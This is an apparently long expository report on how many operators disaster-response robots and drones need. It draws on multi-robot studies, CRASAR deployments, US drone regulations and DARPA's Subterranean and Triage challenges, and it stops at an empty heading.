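*Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared alarms that were 90% reliable with alarms that were 50% reliable. The unreliable system missed some problems but raised no false alarms. Operators resolved more failures with the more reliable alarms, but their workload also rose because they received more alerts. Showing operators all the alarms worked as well overall as showing them only the quickest repair.

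Robots with more reliable alarms spent less time stranded and brought more survivors into view, but operators overlooked a larger share of them. When operators could see the whole panel, those with unreliable alarms looked at the camera pictures more often, and so had a better chance of spotting people. That benefit does not justify unreliable alarms. A better remedy would be to have robots also ask operators to check for possible survivors, so that repairs are not the only task with an alarm.

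Even good recognition software will overlook some survivors, and the robot won't ask for help with the ones it misses. The operator therefore needs time to check unflagged images, or someone else has to check them. To catch robots that stop without reporting a problem, the base station can raise an alarm when a robot has not moved or sent any data for a set time. This alarm won't detect a problem such as a dusty lens if the robot keeps moving and sending data.

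How many false alarms a team should accept depends on how busy the operator is. In the example, an operator with four robots is free 40% of the time and has time to check doubtful shapes. With ten robots, the operator is busy 98% of the time, so every extra false alarm delays other work. A team that wants sensitive detection therefore has to give each operator fewer robots or add a second operator.

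### Several operators and one pool of robots

Two operators can divide the robots between them or share a single pool. Sharing has an advantage in theory, because requests go into a common queue and whoever is free takes the next one. If the robots are divided, one operator may have three waiting while the other has none.

Suppose two operators look after 12 of the ground robots that work for 100 seconds and then need 20 seconds of help. If each operator takes six, on average 8.1 robots are running and a request waits 28 seconds. If they share all 12, 8.6 are running and the wait falls to 20 seconds. This small gain in running robots depends on both operators being able to help any robot equally quickly. An operator who has never dealt with a robot may need longer to understand its situation. If sharing added five seconds to the time needed for each request, fewer robots would probably be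 running than if the operators divided them.

Gao and colleagues compared sharing the robots with dividing them in 24 pairs of operators who supervised 24 simulated robots. The robots planned their own routes, and the operators looked for survivors. Sharing made no significant difference to the number of survivors found, overlooked or marked in the wrong place, but it lowered the workload. The busier member of a pair that shared the robots had less to do than the busier member of a pair that divided them. Stronger operators seem to have taken over some work from weaker ones.

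Pairs with a common pool of robots also had to talk more, averaging 178 seconds of a 25-minute session compared with 53 seconds for the others. The talking may have been useful, since the pairs who shared robots and talked more made fewer errors. The same coordination would be harder on a noisy site or between operators in different places.

Operators who can share a pool of robots sometimes divide it instead. In the 24-robot experiment by Wang and colleagues, eight of the 15 pairs with automatic route planning shared the robots and three divided them. When pairs had to set waypoints themselves, only three shared the robots and nine divided them. The rest switched between arrangements. Dividing the robots is sensible when each needs a continuous plan, because two people sending one robot in different directions would waste time.

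Pairs who shared the robots found more survivors and marked them more accurately than pairs who divided them, though they also overlooked more. This is weak evidence for sharing, because most of the pairs who shared also had automatic planning, which was itself an advantage. The robots rarely got stuck, so the experiment hardly tested whether two people clear a queue of requests better than one. Sharing also caused some confusion, with operators later deleting nearly half the survivor marks in shared pools, compared with about 16% when each person had their own robots.

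Operators can also divide the work by task. In the bomb and mine search by Whetten and colleagues, pairs in which one person ran most of the mine-clearing robots tended to find more mines (correlation 0.89), though with so few pairs this may partly reflect which people were good at the task. They found no such pattern for bombs. In a rescue, one operator could free stuck robots while another checked pictures of possible survivors, so that a difficult repair would never delay those checks. But one operator may be idle while the other's requests pile up.

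A second operator can also help by leaving both people with time to spare. In their computer model of spare attention, Whetten and colleagues compared one operator running ten robots at full capacity with two running five each. The pair achieved more, even after the model subtracted 20% for communication overhead, but each operator's fan-out was half as high.

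## Crew sizes at real disasters and the limits on drones

In the simulators, two people could look after 24 robots, but at real disasters it has usually taken two or three people to run a single robot. This is partly because people drove or flew most of the real robots by hand. The simulators also left out much of the work, such as handling a cable, watching for other aircraft and sorting the pictures after a flight.

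### The World Trade Center, 2001

The first known use of robots in urban search and rescue followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the first ten days, when there was still some hope of finding survivors. Robin Murphy led one of four teams of scientists working under the newly formed Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR). Fire, police and National Guard commanders directed the teams at first. After 13 September, most requests for robots and operators came from federal task forces. The response was the first chance to study people working with robots in a real rescue (Casper and Murphy, 2003, *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response*).

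Operators drove every robot by remote control, so nobody could run more than one at a time. The model they used most was about the size of a shoebox, which was possible only because its batteries stayed outside with the operator and a cable carried power and commands to the robot.

The cable needed a second person to handle it. On an average run, the handler pulled it 7.75 times to stop it tangling and 9.25 times to help the robot climb an obstacle or get deeper into the rubble. That is more than two pulls a minute, over half of which helped move the robot. Software that steered the robot would not have replaced the handler.

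Even the one wireless robot that went into the rubble had a safety rope, which the crew pulled to right the robot when it flipped over. Seven minutes into the run, the robot lost its radio link on the way back to the entrance. The rope broke when the crew tried to pull the robot out, and they never recovered it.

Searching took up little of the crews' time. Task forces called the robots out eight times in those ten days but used them on only four shifts, in eight gaps in the rubble. The average visit to a gap lasted 6 minutes and 44 seconds. On one 12-hour shift, a group of nine people with two robots searched for 13 minutes. Both robots broke down in the same gap. Two people went back to the rescuers' base, four miles away, for a spare robot, and two people used its parts to repair the broken ones. The group had 4.5 people per robot, but most of them spent most of the shift waiting.

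More robots would have done little to shorten the wait. Rescuers underused the robots mainly because there were few places to search, though Murphy thinks it was probably also because none of the task forces knew about them. Human search teams also often spent a whole shift without getting onto the pile because it was unsafe.

The robots found about ten sets of human remains and no survivors. In one gap, the camera showed three sets of remains, but the task force members who watched the pictures identified only a torso. Fire rescue staff in Florida later spotted a head and a hand on the videotape. The missed remains are a reason to have someone whose only job is to look, but extra viewers alone would not have been enough, since many people at the site had watched the same pictures repeatedly. Murphy suspects that tiredness made the remains harder to see. A rested viewer, perhaps far from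 the site, might have done better.

Murphy expected rescuers to keep using robots much as they use dogs. A handler carries the robot to a promising gap, sends it in, studies the result with other rescuers and moves on to the next. In 2004, Murphy thought that having hundreds of insect-like robots search the rubble and report to one operator would be impractical and would conflict with how rescue teams are organised.

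### Where the 2:1 and 3:1 ratios come from

*Emergency Management Systems and Algorithms* (Bi and Gelenbe, 2019) gives a ratio of two people, or even three, to one robot. The 2008 handbook chapter by Murphy and colleagues gives the same range. Two people per robot fits ground robots and three fits drones, but the evidence for the two figures differs.

The cable handlers at the World Trade Center are direct evidence of two-person crews for ground robots. *Gnirut* (Viganò and Sempreboni, 2018) attributes the separate claim that two people work better than one to studies from the early 2000s, including a field study by Burke, Murphy and colleagues of a disaster training exercise. Burke and colleagues also reported the ninefold gain in performance when two operators worked together.

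If that gain held generally, two people sharing one robot would achieve 4.5 times as much as the same two people with a robot each. Raising the fan-out from half a robot per person to one would then make the search much worse. But the gain probably depends on how hard it was to drive and look for victims at once with the displays of the time. Software that did either job would reduce the benefit of a second person.

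The figure of three people per drone comes from flights CRASAR made three months after Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast in 2005. For eight days, its crews flew a small helicopter drone around damaged multistorey buildings, repeating the kinds of missions they would fly in an emergency. Murphy and colleagues concluded that flying safely so close to buildings took a pilot, a mission specialist to run the camera, and a flight director to oversee safety and keep track of the whole situation. Nobody was trapped in the buildings, so the flights are better evidence about inspecting structures than about finding survivors.

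Military crews were no smaller. Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012), in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review*, found that most situations still required several people per unmanned vehicle, and that armed forces had not yet achieved the goal of one operator for several vehicles. In a 2018 proposal for an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, Viganò and Sempreboni thought one person would soon be able to manage five robots for all kinds of tasks, but they cite no measurements for this.

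These ratios also depend on which robots are counted. According to Murphy and colleagues, ground robots in 2004 ran for an average of 20 hours between breakdowns, so a crew would bring two or three in case one failed. A crew of three with one drone in the air and two spares has three people per drone if only the flying drone is counted, but one person per drone if the spares are included.

### Driving, looking and keeping safe

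In a 2010 passage that Viganò and Sempreboni quote, Murphy and Burke argued that researchers often ignored safety and pursued an "arbitrary goal" of one person for many robots. They wanted the human-robot ratio that best protects the crew, the bystanders and the robots while still using people efficiently.

Researchers studied crew size by looking at what each person has to watch. The drone pilot watches the drone and the obstacles near it. The camera operator watches the picture, which may show a window on the fourth floor. Somebody else has to notice a helicopter approaching from behind or a family walking under the flight path. One person can safely do two of these jobs only if doing one doesn't mean looking away from the other for too long.

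Murphy and Burke's second argument concerns the purpose of the flight. Murphy explains in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* that many missions are meant to let people see a distant place for themselves in real time. A drone that flies itself can carry a camera to a cracked wall, but an engineer still has to look at the crack to decide whether the wall is safe. Murphy and Burke therefore concluded that no advance in autonomy would eliminate the human from such missions.

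The rule of thumb usually attributed to Murphy and Burke is

people = vehicles + payloads + 1.

A payload is the equipment a vehicle carries for its mission, such as a camera. The extra person is responsible for safety. A single camera drone therefore needs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 people, the same crew that CRASAR used after Katrina.

Two camera drones need five people, or 2.5 each, and ten need 21, or 2.1 each. With *N* camera drones,

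people per drone = 2 + 1/*N*.

Each drone keeps its own pilot and camera operator, just as each ground robot in the earlier example had its own safety officer walking beside it, so the ratio of people to drones never falls below two. If software did all the flying but a person still watched each camera, the ratio would approach one. It could fall well below one only if software also watched the cameras or one person watched many of them.

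Under the rule, safety counts as one job however many drones there are. That seems optimistic for two drones on opposite sides of a building, because one person can't see both. The rule may be too strict for a drone that maps an empty field by itself, since nobody needs to watch the camera during the flight. It is best used as a starting point, with the team having to justify leaving anyone out.

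### The case for smaller crews

Trained people are expensive to employ, and there may not be enough of them after a large earthquake. A fire service with six can fly two drones with crews of three, or three with crews of two. If the smaller crews are nearly as safe and miss few survivors, the third drone could search another street.

In *Modeling Human Workload in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Moore, Ivie and colleagues (2014) studied drone crews in wilderness search and rescue to find out which jobs could be combined. Their crew had an operator, a video analyst and a mission manager. A fourth role, the "parent search", connected the drone crew to the wider search.

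They modelled each person, each screen and the drone as a separate machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. The analyst might be watching video, for example, and move to a new state when something appears on the screen. Each change takes time and can send a signal to somebody else. From this they calculated three kinds of workload:

- *Resource workload* rises when several signals reach a person at once, especially through the same sense. Hearing the radio while watching video is easier than watching two videos.
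- *Decision workload* rises with the number of options a person has to choose from and the time the choice takes.
- *Temporal workload* rises when new tasks arrive quickly or have to be finished by a certain time.

A program then ran through the possible sequences of events and recorded how each kind of workload changed over time. In principle, one person could do two jobs, even demanding ones, if their busy periods never overlap.

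In the first of two test cases, the analyst found the missing person without complications. Workload was low to moderate for the first 40 steps, then rose sharply as information passed constantly between the operators and their screens. The crew would have coped with one person fewer for most of the flight, but the operator and analyst both appear to get busier when the search succeeds, which counts against merging their jobs.

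In the second case, the drone's battery suddenly failed and the drone crashed before the operator could land it. Temporal workload jumped and returned to normal five steps later. An average over the whole flight would have hidden this peak, even though it was the only part of the flight that determined whether the drone would be lost.

The model doesn't show that a smaller crew is safe. Its workload values have no units, and Moore and colleagues checked only whether workload peaked where they expected. One unexpected peak turned out to be an error in the simulator. They left tests with real people for later. Their method could help a team decide which combinations of jobs to test, but the team would still need to run the tests.

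### Drone squads at Kilauea and Hurricane Michael

By 2018, CRASAR often flew with fewer than three people per drone. That May, it sent five pilots to the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii, where they made 28 flights by day and 16 by night. The team formed three squads. Two had a pilot, a visual observer who watched the sky and the drone, and a data manager. The third had only a pilot and an observer. If all three squads were flying, eight people operated three drones, or about 2.7 people per drone.

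The ratio of people to drones had hardly changed since 2005, but the crew's jobs had. None of the squads had a separate camera operator, so the pilot or someone else must have done that work, and two squads had added a person to manage the data.

After Hurricane Michael hit Florida in October 2018, 11 pilots in six squads made 80 flights in four days. Most squads had a pilot and usually an observer, because manned aircraft, news drones and unauthorised flyers crowded the area. Squads with more than one pilot rotated them so that each could rest. Fan-out does not count observers or relief pilots. An experiment lasts perhaps 25 minutes, but the crew at Kilauea worked for more than 24 hours on 17 and 18 May. If two pilots have to alternate to keep one drone flying all day, the ratio is half a drone per pilot.

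Problems at Kilauea show what could go wrong with a larger fleet. During a night flight near power lines, electromagnetic interference made a drone change direction at random, and the pilot had to concentrate on flying it, so a second drone would have gone unattended. Another night, a squad had to fly the same automatic mapping mission three times because the first two flights did not record the pictures correctly. On a third occasion, a drone with autonomous software only hovered because somebody had left an altitude limit from an earlier flight in its settings, an error that would have stopped all five drones in a fleet if it had been copied to each of them.

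Murphy thinks lack of sleep probably caused the last two problems, since little else had changed. That is hard to prove from a handful of incidents, but it fits the general record, in which human error caused more than half of the failures in disaster robot deployments. An operator who can manage five drones in a laboratory may manage fewer near a volcano, wearing a gas mask after a night without sleep.

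The most dangerous mistake happened after Hurricane Michael. Two squads were mapping neighbouring areas, and one had drawn an area that overlapped the other's. Both drones reached the overlap at the same time and altitude. One squad noticed, changed its drone's altitude and abandoned the mission. It was unclear whether the other squad had noticed.

One pilot with a shared map might have avoided this by planning both flights together. Software can also keep the drones of one fleet apart, as long as they all use it. But neither would have helped with a news helicopter or an unauthorised drone that was not on the map, and these aircraft were the reason for having observers.

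### Why a hand-flown drone takes a whole pilot

A ground robot usually stops when its operator ignores it, but a drone stays in the air, and any error caused by wind or a faulty sensor continues until somebody corrects it. After Hurricane Katrina, the crews flew drones between 1 and 3 metres from buildings. If a gust pushes a drone towards a wall 2 metres away at 1 metre per second, the pilot has two seconds to react.

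With a neglect time of two seconds and 20 seconds of attention per visit, the 2003 equation gives a fan-out of 2/20 + 1, or 1.1. Even this is too high, because the equation assumes that a neglected robot only loses effectiveness, while a drone neglected for too long may crash and end the mission. A pilot would therefore want to return well before the neglect time ran out, which lowers the fan-out to about one.

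An operator can leave a drone unattended for longer if it holds its position and avoids obstacles on its own. Murphy and colleagues recommended these functions for flights close to buildings. However, holding position often depends on satellite signals, which are least reliable beside tall structures, where the pilot needs them most.

Looking for survivors also competes with flying for the pilot's attention. A pilot who is watching the drone and the wires, branches and loose debris around it can't study the camera picture closely enough to notice a hand behind a curtain, so they have to stop the drone to search a row of windows properly. A second person makes the search faster, but then each person accounts for only half a drone.

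Short flights lower the figure further. After Katrina, the crews took five to eight minutes to inspect each side of a building. Suppose a drone flies for eight minutes and then spends four on the ground while the crew changes the battery and plans the next flight. It is in the air two thirds of the time, so the pilot's fan-out is 0.67 by the 2004 method of counting active robots. If the flight needs a crew of three, it takes 4.5 people to keep an average of one drone in the air. A second drone with a fresh battery would shorten the gaps, but the pilot would still fly only one at a time.

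Mapping is different because software can fly the whole route. Suppose a drone maps a neighbourhood by itself for 15 minutes and needs five minutes of the pilot's time for launch, landing and a new battery. The 2003 equation gives a fan-out of 4. The pilots in the simulation by Xu and colleagues could supervise even more drones because software flew them between known inspection points.

Somebody still has to turn the pictures into a map. If that takes 30 minutes per flight and the pilot spends 5 minutes on each 20-minute cycle, every cycle creates 35 minutes of work. The team then needs 1.75 people per drone, even though one pilot could fly four drones.

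In 2021, drone squads from several agencies made about 600 flights over the collapsed Champlain Towers South in Surfside, Florida. Murphy writes in *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR* that flying was easy but processing the data quickly enough to share it was hard. Better automatic flight would have added to the backlog of unprocessed data unless the processing had improved too.

### How much autonomy rescuers wanted

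Rescuers have sometimes turned down autonomy they already had. During the response to Hurricane Katrina, fixed-wing drones could follow waypoints by themselves, but responders preferred to direct them. Murphy and colleagues took this as a sign that people wanted a drone to act as an extension of themselves.

At Surfside, the squads used drones to give crews on the ground live views, and for mapping, structural analysis and public information. Only the mapping flights were autonomous. The squads passed over a model with the most advanced obstacle avoidance and mostly chose one that was reliable, easy to carry and recharge, and good enough for work indoors and outdoors, by day and by night. Obstacle avoidance might have let each pilot manage more drones, but no pilot was trying to fly several at once, so the squads valued it less than reliability.

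In Uncrewed Systems Technology's *In conversation* (2025), Murphy recalled expecting rescue robots to be fully autonomous, but learning from experience that people and robots had to cooperate, because disasters differ so much that nobody can simulate everything a robot will meet. Murphy still wanted robots to handle the tiresome details of teleoperation so that the operator could stop and work out what was going on. In the fan-out equation, this would shorten the operator's visits to each robot but might not free the operator to leave it.

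Murphy also wanted construction engineers to see the robot's pictures, since they have to plan how to get a survivor out. These viewers make the ratio harder to calculate. An engineer would be at the site even without a robot, so it seems wrong to count them as part of its crew. But if a search depends on an engineer watching the screen for an hour, using the robot requires that hour of work.

A lack of training also limits crews. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems Technology that rescue services often get ground robots donated by the military, and that a robot bought for a rare kind of disaster may sit unused for years until nobody knows how to operate it. A crew that arrives at a disaster has about 20 minutes to get its robot working. An extra person who knows the machine may help more in that time than a second robot.

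### What US law allows

The law may bar a pilot from flying several drones at once, even if the pilot could do so safely. In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation rules covers most flights by small drones. Under 14 CFR 107.35, a person can't fly more than one drone at a time, or act as the responsible pilot or visual observer for more than one. Two squads therefore can't share an observer to reduce their combined crew, even if both drones are in plain view.

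The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this limit for an applicant who shows that the operation would be safe. Public agencies, such as fire departments, can also fly under a separate FAA authorisation instead of Part 107, subject to its own conditions. One fire department pilot can therefore legally fly several drones, but the department has to arrange this with the FAA, preferably before a disaster.

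ASSURE (2021), an alliance of drone safety researchers, reported to the FAA that emergency management and wildland firefighting are among the uses that would benefit from changing the rule that limits each pilot to one drone. The benefit would come mainly from flights that software can handle, such as mapping. It would rarely be sensible for a pilot flying by hand beside a damaged building to fly a second drone, even if the law allowed it.

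The FAA has proposed rules, called Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects them to transform emergency response, inspection and deliveries if the safety requirements are right. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to finish the rules. By 30 November, the White House office that reviews regulations had held them for 143 days (Gayed, 2026, *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule*). They were still under federal review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

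Flying drones out of sight and flying several at once require separate permissions, and a rescue team would need both for one person to supervise drones in different streets. Suppose a team has three drones, each with a pilot and an observer, so six people in all. If one pilot could legally supervise all three drones, the team would need four people, one pilot and three observers. If the drones could also fly without observers, one person might be enough to fly them. But if somebody still had to watch each camera for survivors, the team would again need four people.

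## Competitions and field trials with small robot teams

Contest rules can limit the number of operators to test how few people can run the robots, which responders have no reason to do at a real disaster. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has set such limits in two contests, first in a search for objects underground and later in a search for injured people. Both used physical robots in places unfamiliar to the teams. Between the two contests, Australian researchers ran a controlled trial to find out how much an operator adds to robots that can already explore by themselves.

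### One operator underground

In the Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to find hidden objects. The final took place in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky. The objects included ropes, backpacks, mobile phones and mannequins that represented survivors and were visible to thermal cameras. A team scored one point for each object it correctly identified and located to within 5 metres. The main runs lasted 60 minutes.

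Each team in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge had one operator for all its robots. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked for CSIRO Data61, a team from Australia's national science agency, the company Emesent and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The team tied for the highest score in the final but came second on the tie-breaker, the time of the last detection. CERBERUS won (Robotics 24/7, *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event*).

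CSIRO's operators could drive a robot by joystick, give it waypoints or leave it to explore, but they found directed autonomy the most effective. As the map grows, the software lists jobs, such as exploring a side passage that no robot has entered. Each robot calculates how well placed and equipped it is for a job, and the best candidate takes it. The operator can add a job, draw a region on the map for the robots to explore first, or give priority to any route that crosses a chosen region. The last option is useful when nobody knows how much space lies beyond the region. In the apartment block, for example, the operator could mark the cellar door without knowing how large the cellar was.

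Marking a region probably takes no longer with six robots than with one, because the software, not the operator, chooses which robot to send. Olsen and Wood expected that choice to take operators longer as teams grew.

### Out of radio range

Rock and concrete block radio signals, so an underground robot often loses contact with its operator. CSIRO's robots dropped small relay nodes to extend the network, and they also passed data to one another. A robot with unsent data drove back towards the base until it had uploaded everything. If it met another robot on the way, that robot could carry the data instead. Because the robots shared their maps, any of them could explore a passage that another had not.

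Lost communications put a different limit on fan-out from the one in the equations. A robot that is out of radio range can't receive help, however much free time the operator has, so it has to handle any problem on its own until it returns. If it leaves range for ten minutes and gets stuck after three, the operator receives no help request and can't tell it from a robot that is still exploring. When a robot returns, its detections may arrive all at once, creating a longer queue of checks than if they had arrived evenly over the run.

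The operator still had to place the relay nodes, because software could not yet determine where they should go. Better driving software would not have removed this work. One CSIRO operator said that when a node failed to come online, robots could not reach some places and their data did not come back.

### Why a person checked every detection

The robots' recognition software had to work in unfamiliar places. The team set it to report doubtful shapes so that it would miss few real objects, which produced many false alarms. DARPA limited the number of reports a team could submit. Teams had 40 reports for 20 objects in the earlier rounds but only 45 for 40 in the final, so a team that found every object there could make at most five false reports.

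The operator opened each detection, compared the picture with the software's label and its position on the map, and submitted only the convincing ones. GeekWire described one submission at the Satsop nuclear site in Washington State in 2020, when a CSIRO team member typed in an object's coordinates and a point appeared on the scoreboard.

With several robots, these checks could take up all of the operator's time. For the final, the team had each robot recognise objects it had already seen, so that it sent far fewer detections to the base. The software could then stay sensitive without sending the operator a new picture every time a robot drove past the same helmet.

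Robinson and colleagues also analysed four 60-minute runs that the team staged in natural caves in Queensland. The operators drove robots by hand for a total of 8.65 minutes, or 3.6% of the time. They usually took over to send a robot somewhere new, which led to two extra finds. The team found 16 of 44 objects, and operators spotted two of these by studying the map. Each run scored four points regardless of how much the operator intervened, so the researchers wondered whether the robots needed direction at all.

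### Twelve missions with and without direction

In a field trial, researchers ran twelve 30-minute missions over three days at a CSIRO site in Brisbane. They rearranged the course each day with fences and barrels and hid 16 objects on it. Most missions used three robots, two with tracks and one four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot. Two missions added a second Spot.

Two expert operators took part, each with about 100 runs of experience. On each course, an operator first ran a mission with full control of the robots, then ran a second in which the robots explored without direction.

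Robinson and colleagues call the second condition robot autonomy, but it still involved people. The operator had to confirm every detection before it could score, but did not correct wrong labels or positions. In both conditions, a safety observer followed each robot and could stop it in an emergency. The researchers had placed the relay nodes beforehand, which removed one of the operator's hardest jobs underground.

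| Course | Operator | Robots | Objects found with direction | Objects found without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total (of 96) | | | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues report 90 objects with direction and 81 without, but their lists for the individual missions add up to 79 without direction. The other two are probably objects that the robots found at the very end of one mission and the operator confirmed after time had run out.

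Direction did not change the number of objects found in three of the six pairs, and one pair accounts for most of the overall difference. In the mission where the robots found only seven objects, a new obstacle had left a narrow gap in the course. One robot got through the gap and then stopped because its software generated no further job. The operator thought a couple of waypoints would probably have got it moving again. Another robot in that mission pulled temporary fencing into its tracks, and its safety observer stopped it, so bad luck may explain some of the difference. Without this pair, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80.

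The trial therefore shows that an operator can be very valuable on rare occasions, but six pairs are too few to say how often those occasions arise. Operators can also easily miss them. The robot beyond the gap had not broken down and had nothing to report. Another time, an operator said that they could discover a motor fault only by getting round to that robot and seeing that it hadn't moved.

Directed robots also covered more new ground, 17,714 m² over the six missions compared with 15,937 m² without direction. Safety observers made two emergency stops in the missions with direction and three in those without, a difference too small to mean much. Results varied much more between sites. The same team found 36% of the objects in the caves and at least 82% in Brisbane even without direction, so a fan-out measured on the Brisbane course may be a poor guide to fan-out in a cave or a collapsed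 building.

### How much of the time the operators were driving

In the missions with direction, directed autonomy accounted for 70% of the time and full autonomy for 12%. The operator was not necessarily busy for all of that 70%, because a robot can spend minutes on a job that took seconds to assign.

The paper gives two figures for the share of time spent on teleoperation, 7.6% and 1.25%. The first is based on operators driving robots for an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per mission, and it is slightly too high, since that is 6.8% of a 30-minute mission. The 7.6% probably measures the operator's time and the 1.25% the three robots' combined time. This explains only part of the gap, because 2 minutes 3 seconds is 2.3% of the robots' combined 90 minutes.

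On either figure, driving took up less than a tenth of the operator's time. If driving had been the operator's only work, at about 41 seconds per robot, one person could have managed more than 40 robots. The operators thought three or four were enough. Most of their work was watching the map, deciding where robots should go and checking detections, which joystick time does not measure.

### Found sooner, checked later

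Operators who also directed robots took longer to review and report what the robots had found. They took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to open a detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds for operators whose robots explored without direction. Submitting the report then took them another 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 31 seconds when the robots explored without direction.

These delays cancelled out the time that direction had saved. Robinson and colleagues list detection times for each object, so the two conditions can be compared halfway through the missions.

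| After 15 minutes, total for six missions | With direction | Without direction |
|---|---|---|
| Objects the robots had detected | 57 | 49 |
| Objects the operator had looked at | 46 | 47 |

The same pattern held for the mannequins that represented survivors. Robots with direction detected them after an average of 3 minutes 12 seconds, almost a minute sooner than robots without it. But the operators looked at the pictures after 6 minutes 13 seconds with direction and 5 minutes 56 seconds without it. In one mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, and the operator did not open the picture for another ten minutes.

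The order of the missions may have exaggerated the delays. The mission with direction always came first, and the objects stayed in the same places for the second. By then the operator had seen nearly all of them and could probably recognise the pictures more quickly. Nobody had told the operators to put checks first, either. Still, the result fits what one would expect when help requests queue.

A second person who only checked pictures could have removed most of this delay. Robinson and colleagues suggest instead that operators might control fewer robots, or give up directing them in order to respond faster. Their trial tested none of these three arrangements. The best choice for a rescue team depends on the building. Where robots rarely get stuck, an operator may help survivors more by watching for them than by improving the robots' routes.

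### When to leave the robots alone

Both operators said that watching the robots explore alone had made them trust the robots more. One concluded that their own interventions had saved little time. On an earlier cave run, operators who didn't trust the software had taken over and caused robots to roll over and break. Even people who had done 100 runs intervened more than they needed to. This supports Perkins and colleagues' explanation of why measured fan-out is lower than the robots allow.

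The operators could not always tell beforehand when to step in. One thought the robots' routes would leave them too little time, and was surprised when they covered the area anyway. In other cases, an operator could see that an open area was drawing the robots away from an unexplored tunnel. A display that showed what each robot planned to do next, and why, might help operators tell these cases apart.

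The operators did not think many more robots would have helped. One put the limit at four for a half-hour mission and said the course would have to be much larger to justify more. Another comment was that extra robots had got in each other's way in earlier tests. An operator who had run teams of up to six said it was impossible to micromanage that many. The two missions with four robots found no more objects in total than the two with three robots on the same course. The limit these operators describe is therefore partly due to the course having too little work for extra robots, and it doesn't show how many they could have managed in a larger building.

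The safety observers also made the operator's job easier. One operator was glad to "offload that worry to them". Each of the three robots had its own observer, so the trial needed four people including the operator, a human-robot ratio of 1.33. Without the observers, the operator would have had to watch for a robot heading towards a ditch or a person, and might have managed fewer robots.

### Ten robots and a crew of six

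DARPA's Triage Challenge began in November 2023 and ended three years later. Robots and drones searched a simulated disaster for casualties and estimated from a distance how badly each was hurt, so that medics could go to the worst cases first. Actors and mannequins stood in for the casualties.

DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026), issued in August for the final, set limits on robots and people for each type of course. Four "gates" tested individual skills, and the robots then worked with medics in the team lanes.

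| Course | Main task | Maximum active systems | Maximum crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | Find casualties within 15 minutes | 5 | 5 |
| Gate 2 | Sort casualties within 5 minutes | 2 | 5 |
| Gate 3 | Identify injuries and alertness | 3 | 5 |
| Gate 4 | Measure heart and breathing rates | 2 | 5 |
| Team lanes | Help medics find and treat casualties | 10 | 6 |

A full team in the lanes had 0.6 people per system, far fewer than the two or three people per robot at real disasters. These figures are maximums, though, and the number of active systems can exceed the number of working robots because it includes robots that have broken down on the course and equipment that robots drop, such as a radio relay.

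Each robot under manual control needed its own operator. A team that teleoperated more than two robots could reassign safety officers as operators until it had one for each robot. The crew of six could therefore drive at most six of the ten robots by hand, and the other four would have to navigate by themselves.

To enter the team lanes, a team had to finish in the top four in the gates and have its robots navigate autonomously for at least 60% of each run through the first three gates. In the lanes, reaching 60% again was optional but added 15 points to a score otherwise capped at 100.

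DARPA measured autonomy by counting crew members as teleoperating from when they moved their hands into a marked zone around the controls until they left it, even if they only used a mouse. Sending a robot to another building with one click would count as teleoperation time, although CSIRO's operators would have called it directed autonomy. An operator who watched ten screens throughout the run without touching anything would add no teleoperation time. This measure is easy to apply fairly, but it can't be used to calculate fan-out.

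### Reports that nobody confirms

On every course in the Triage Challenge, software had to find the casualties, assess them and report the results without human help. Crew members could not mark a person in a picture, or confirm or reject the software's assessment. In the Subterranean Challenge, by contrast, CSIRO's operator checked every detection before submitting it.

Automatic reports avoid the wait for an operator. In DARPA's most urgent category, a casualty with life-threatening bleeding needs help within five minutes. In the directed missions in Brisbane, the average time from detection to report was about 3 minutes 24 seconds, which would use up two thirds of those five minutes before a medic set out.

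The price is more false reports. DARPA deducts points for them, and the formula for Gate 1 shows how it weighs speed against accuracy. The scoring software counts the casualties found and the false reports made so far every 5 seconds:

score = 100 × Σ (*L* − 0.5 × *K*) / (*C* × *T*),

where *L* is the number of casualties found by that time, *K* is the number of false reports, *C* is the total number of casualties and *T* is the number of 5-second intervals in the run. The score can't fall below zero.

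Suppose there are ten casualties and a robot finds one after 3 of the 15 minutes. That report earns 8 points, and a false report then would lose 4. If only these points mattered, a robot should report anything more than one-third likely to be a casualty. A limit on the number of reports, which DARPA did not tell teams in advance, makes guessing less attractive.

Under the same formula, waiting 3 minutes 24 seconds for a human check would reduce the value of a real report from 8 points to about 5.7. If the operator caught every false alarm, checking would still raise the score whenever fewer than about 64% of the software's detections were real. A faster check would raise the score even with more accurate software, so whether to check depends on how busy the operator is as well as how accurate the software is.

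Checking detections does not help casualties the software never flags. A RoboScout engineer said in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that casualties may lie half-buried in rubble or behind leaves, or be missing a limb. People recognise them easily, but software will miss them if its training data contained nothing similar. A team could win the Gate 1 prize after finding only 60% of the casualties.

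The Triage Challenge moved human judgement from the operator to the medic. Medics saw each casualty's location and assessment on a phone and then examined the person themselves. If the report was false, the medic had walked to the wrong place. In rubble, where a squad may dig for hours to reach someone, a false report could waste far more time, so a person should probably check the picture before the squad digs.

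### The tornado scenario

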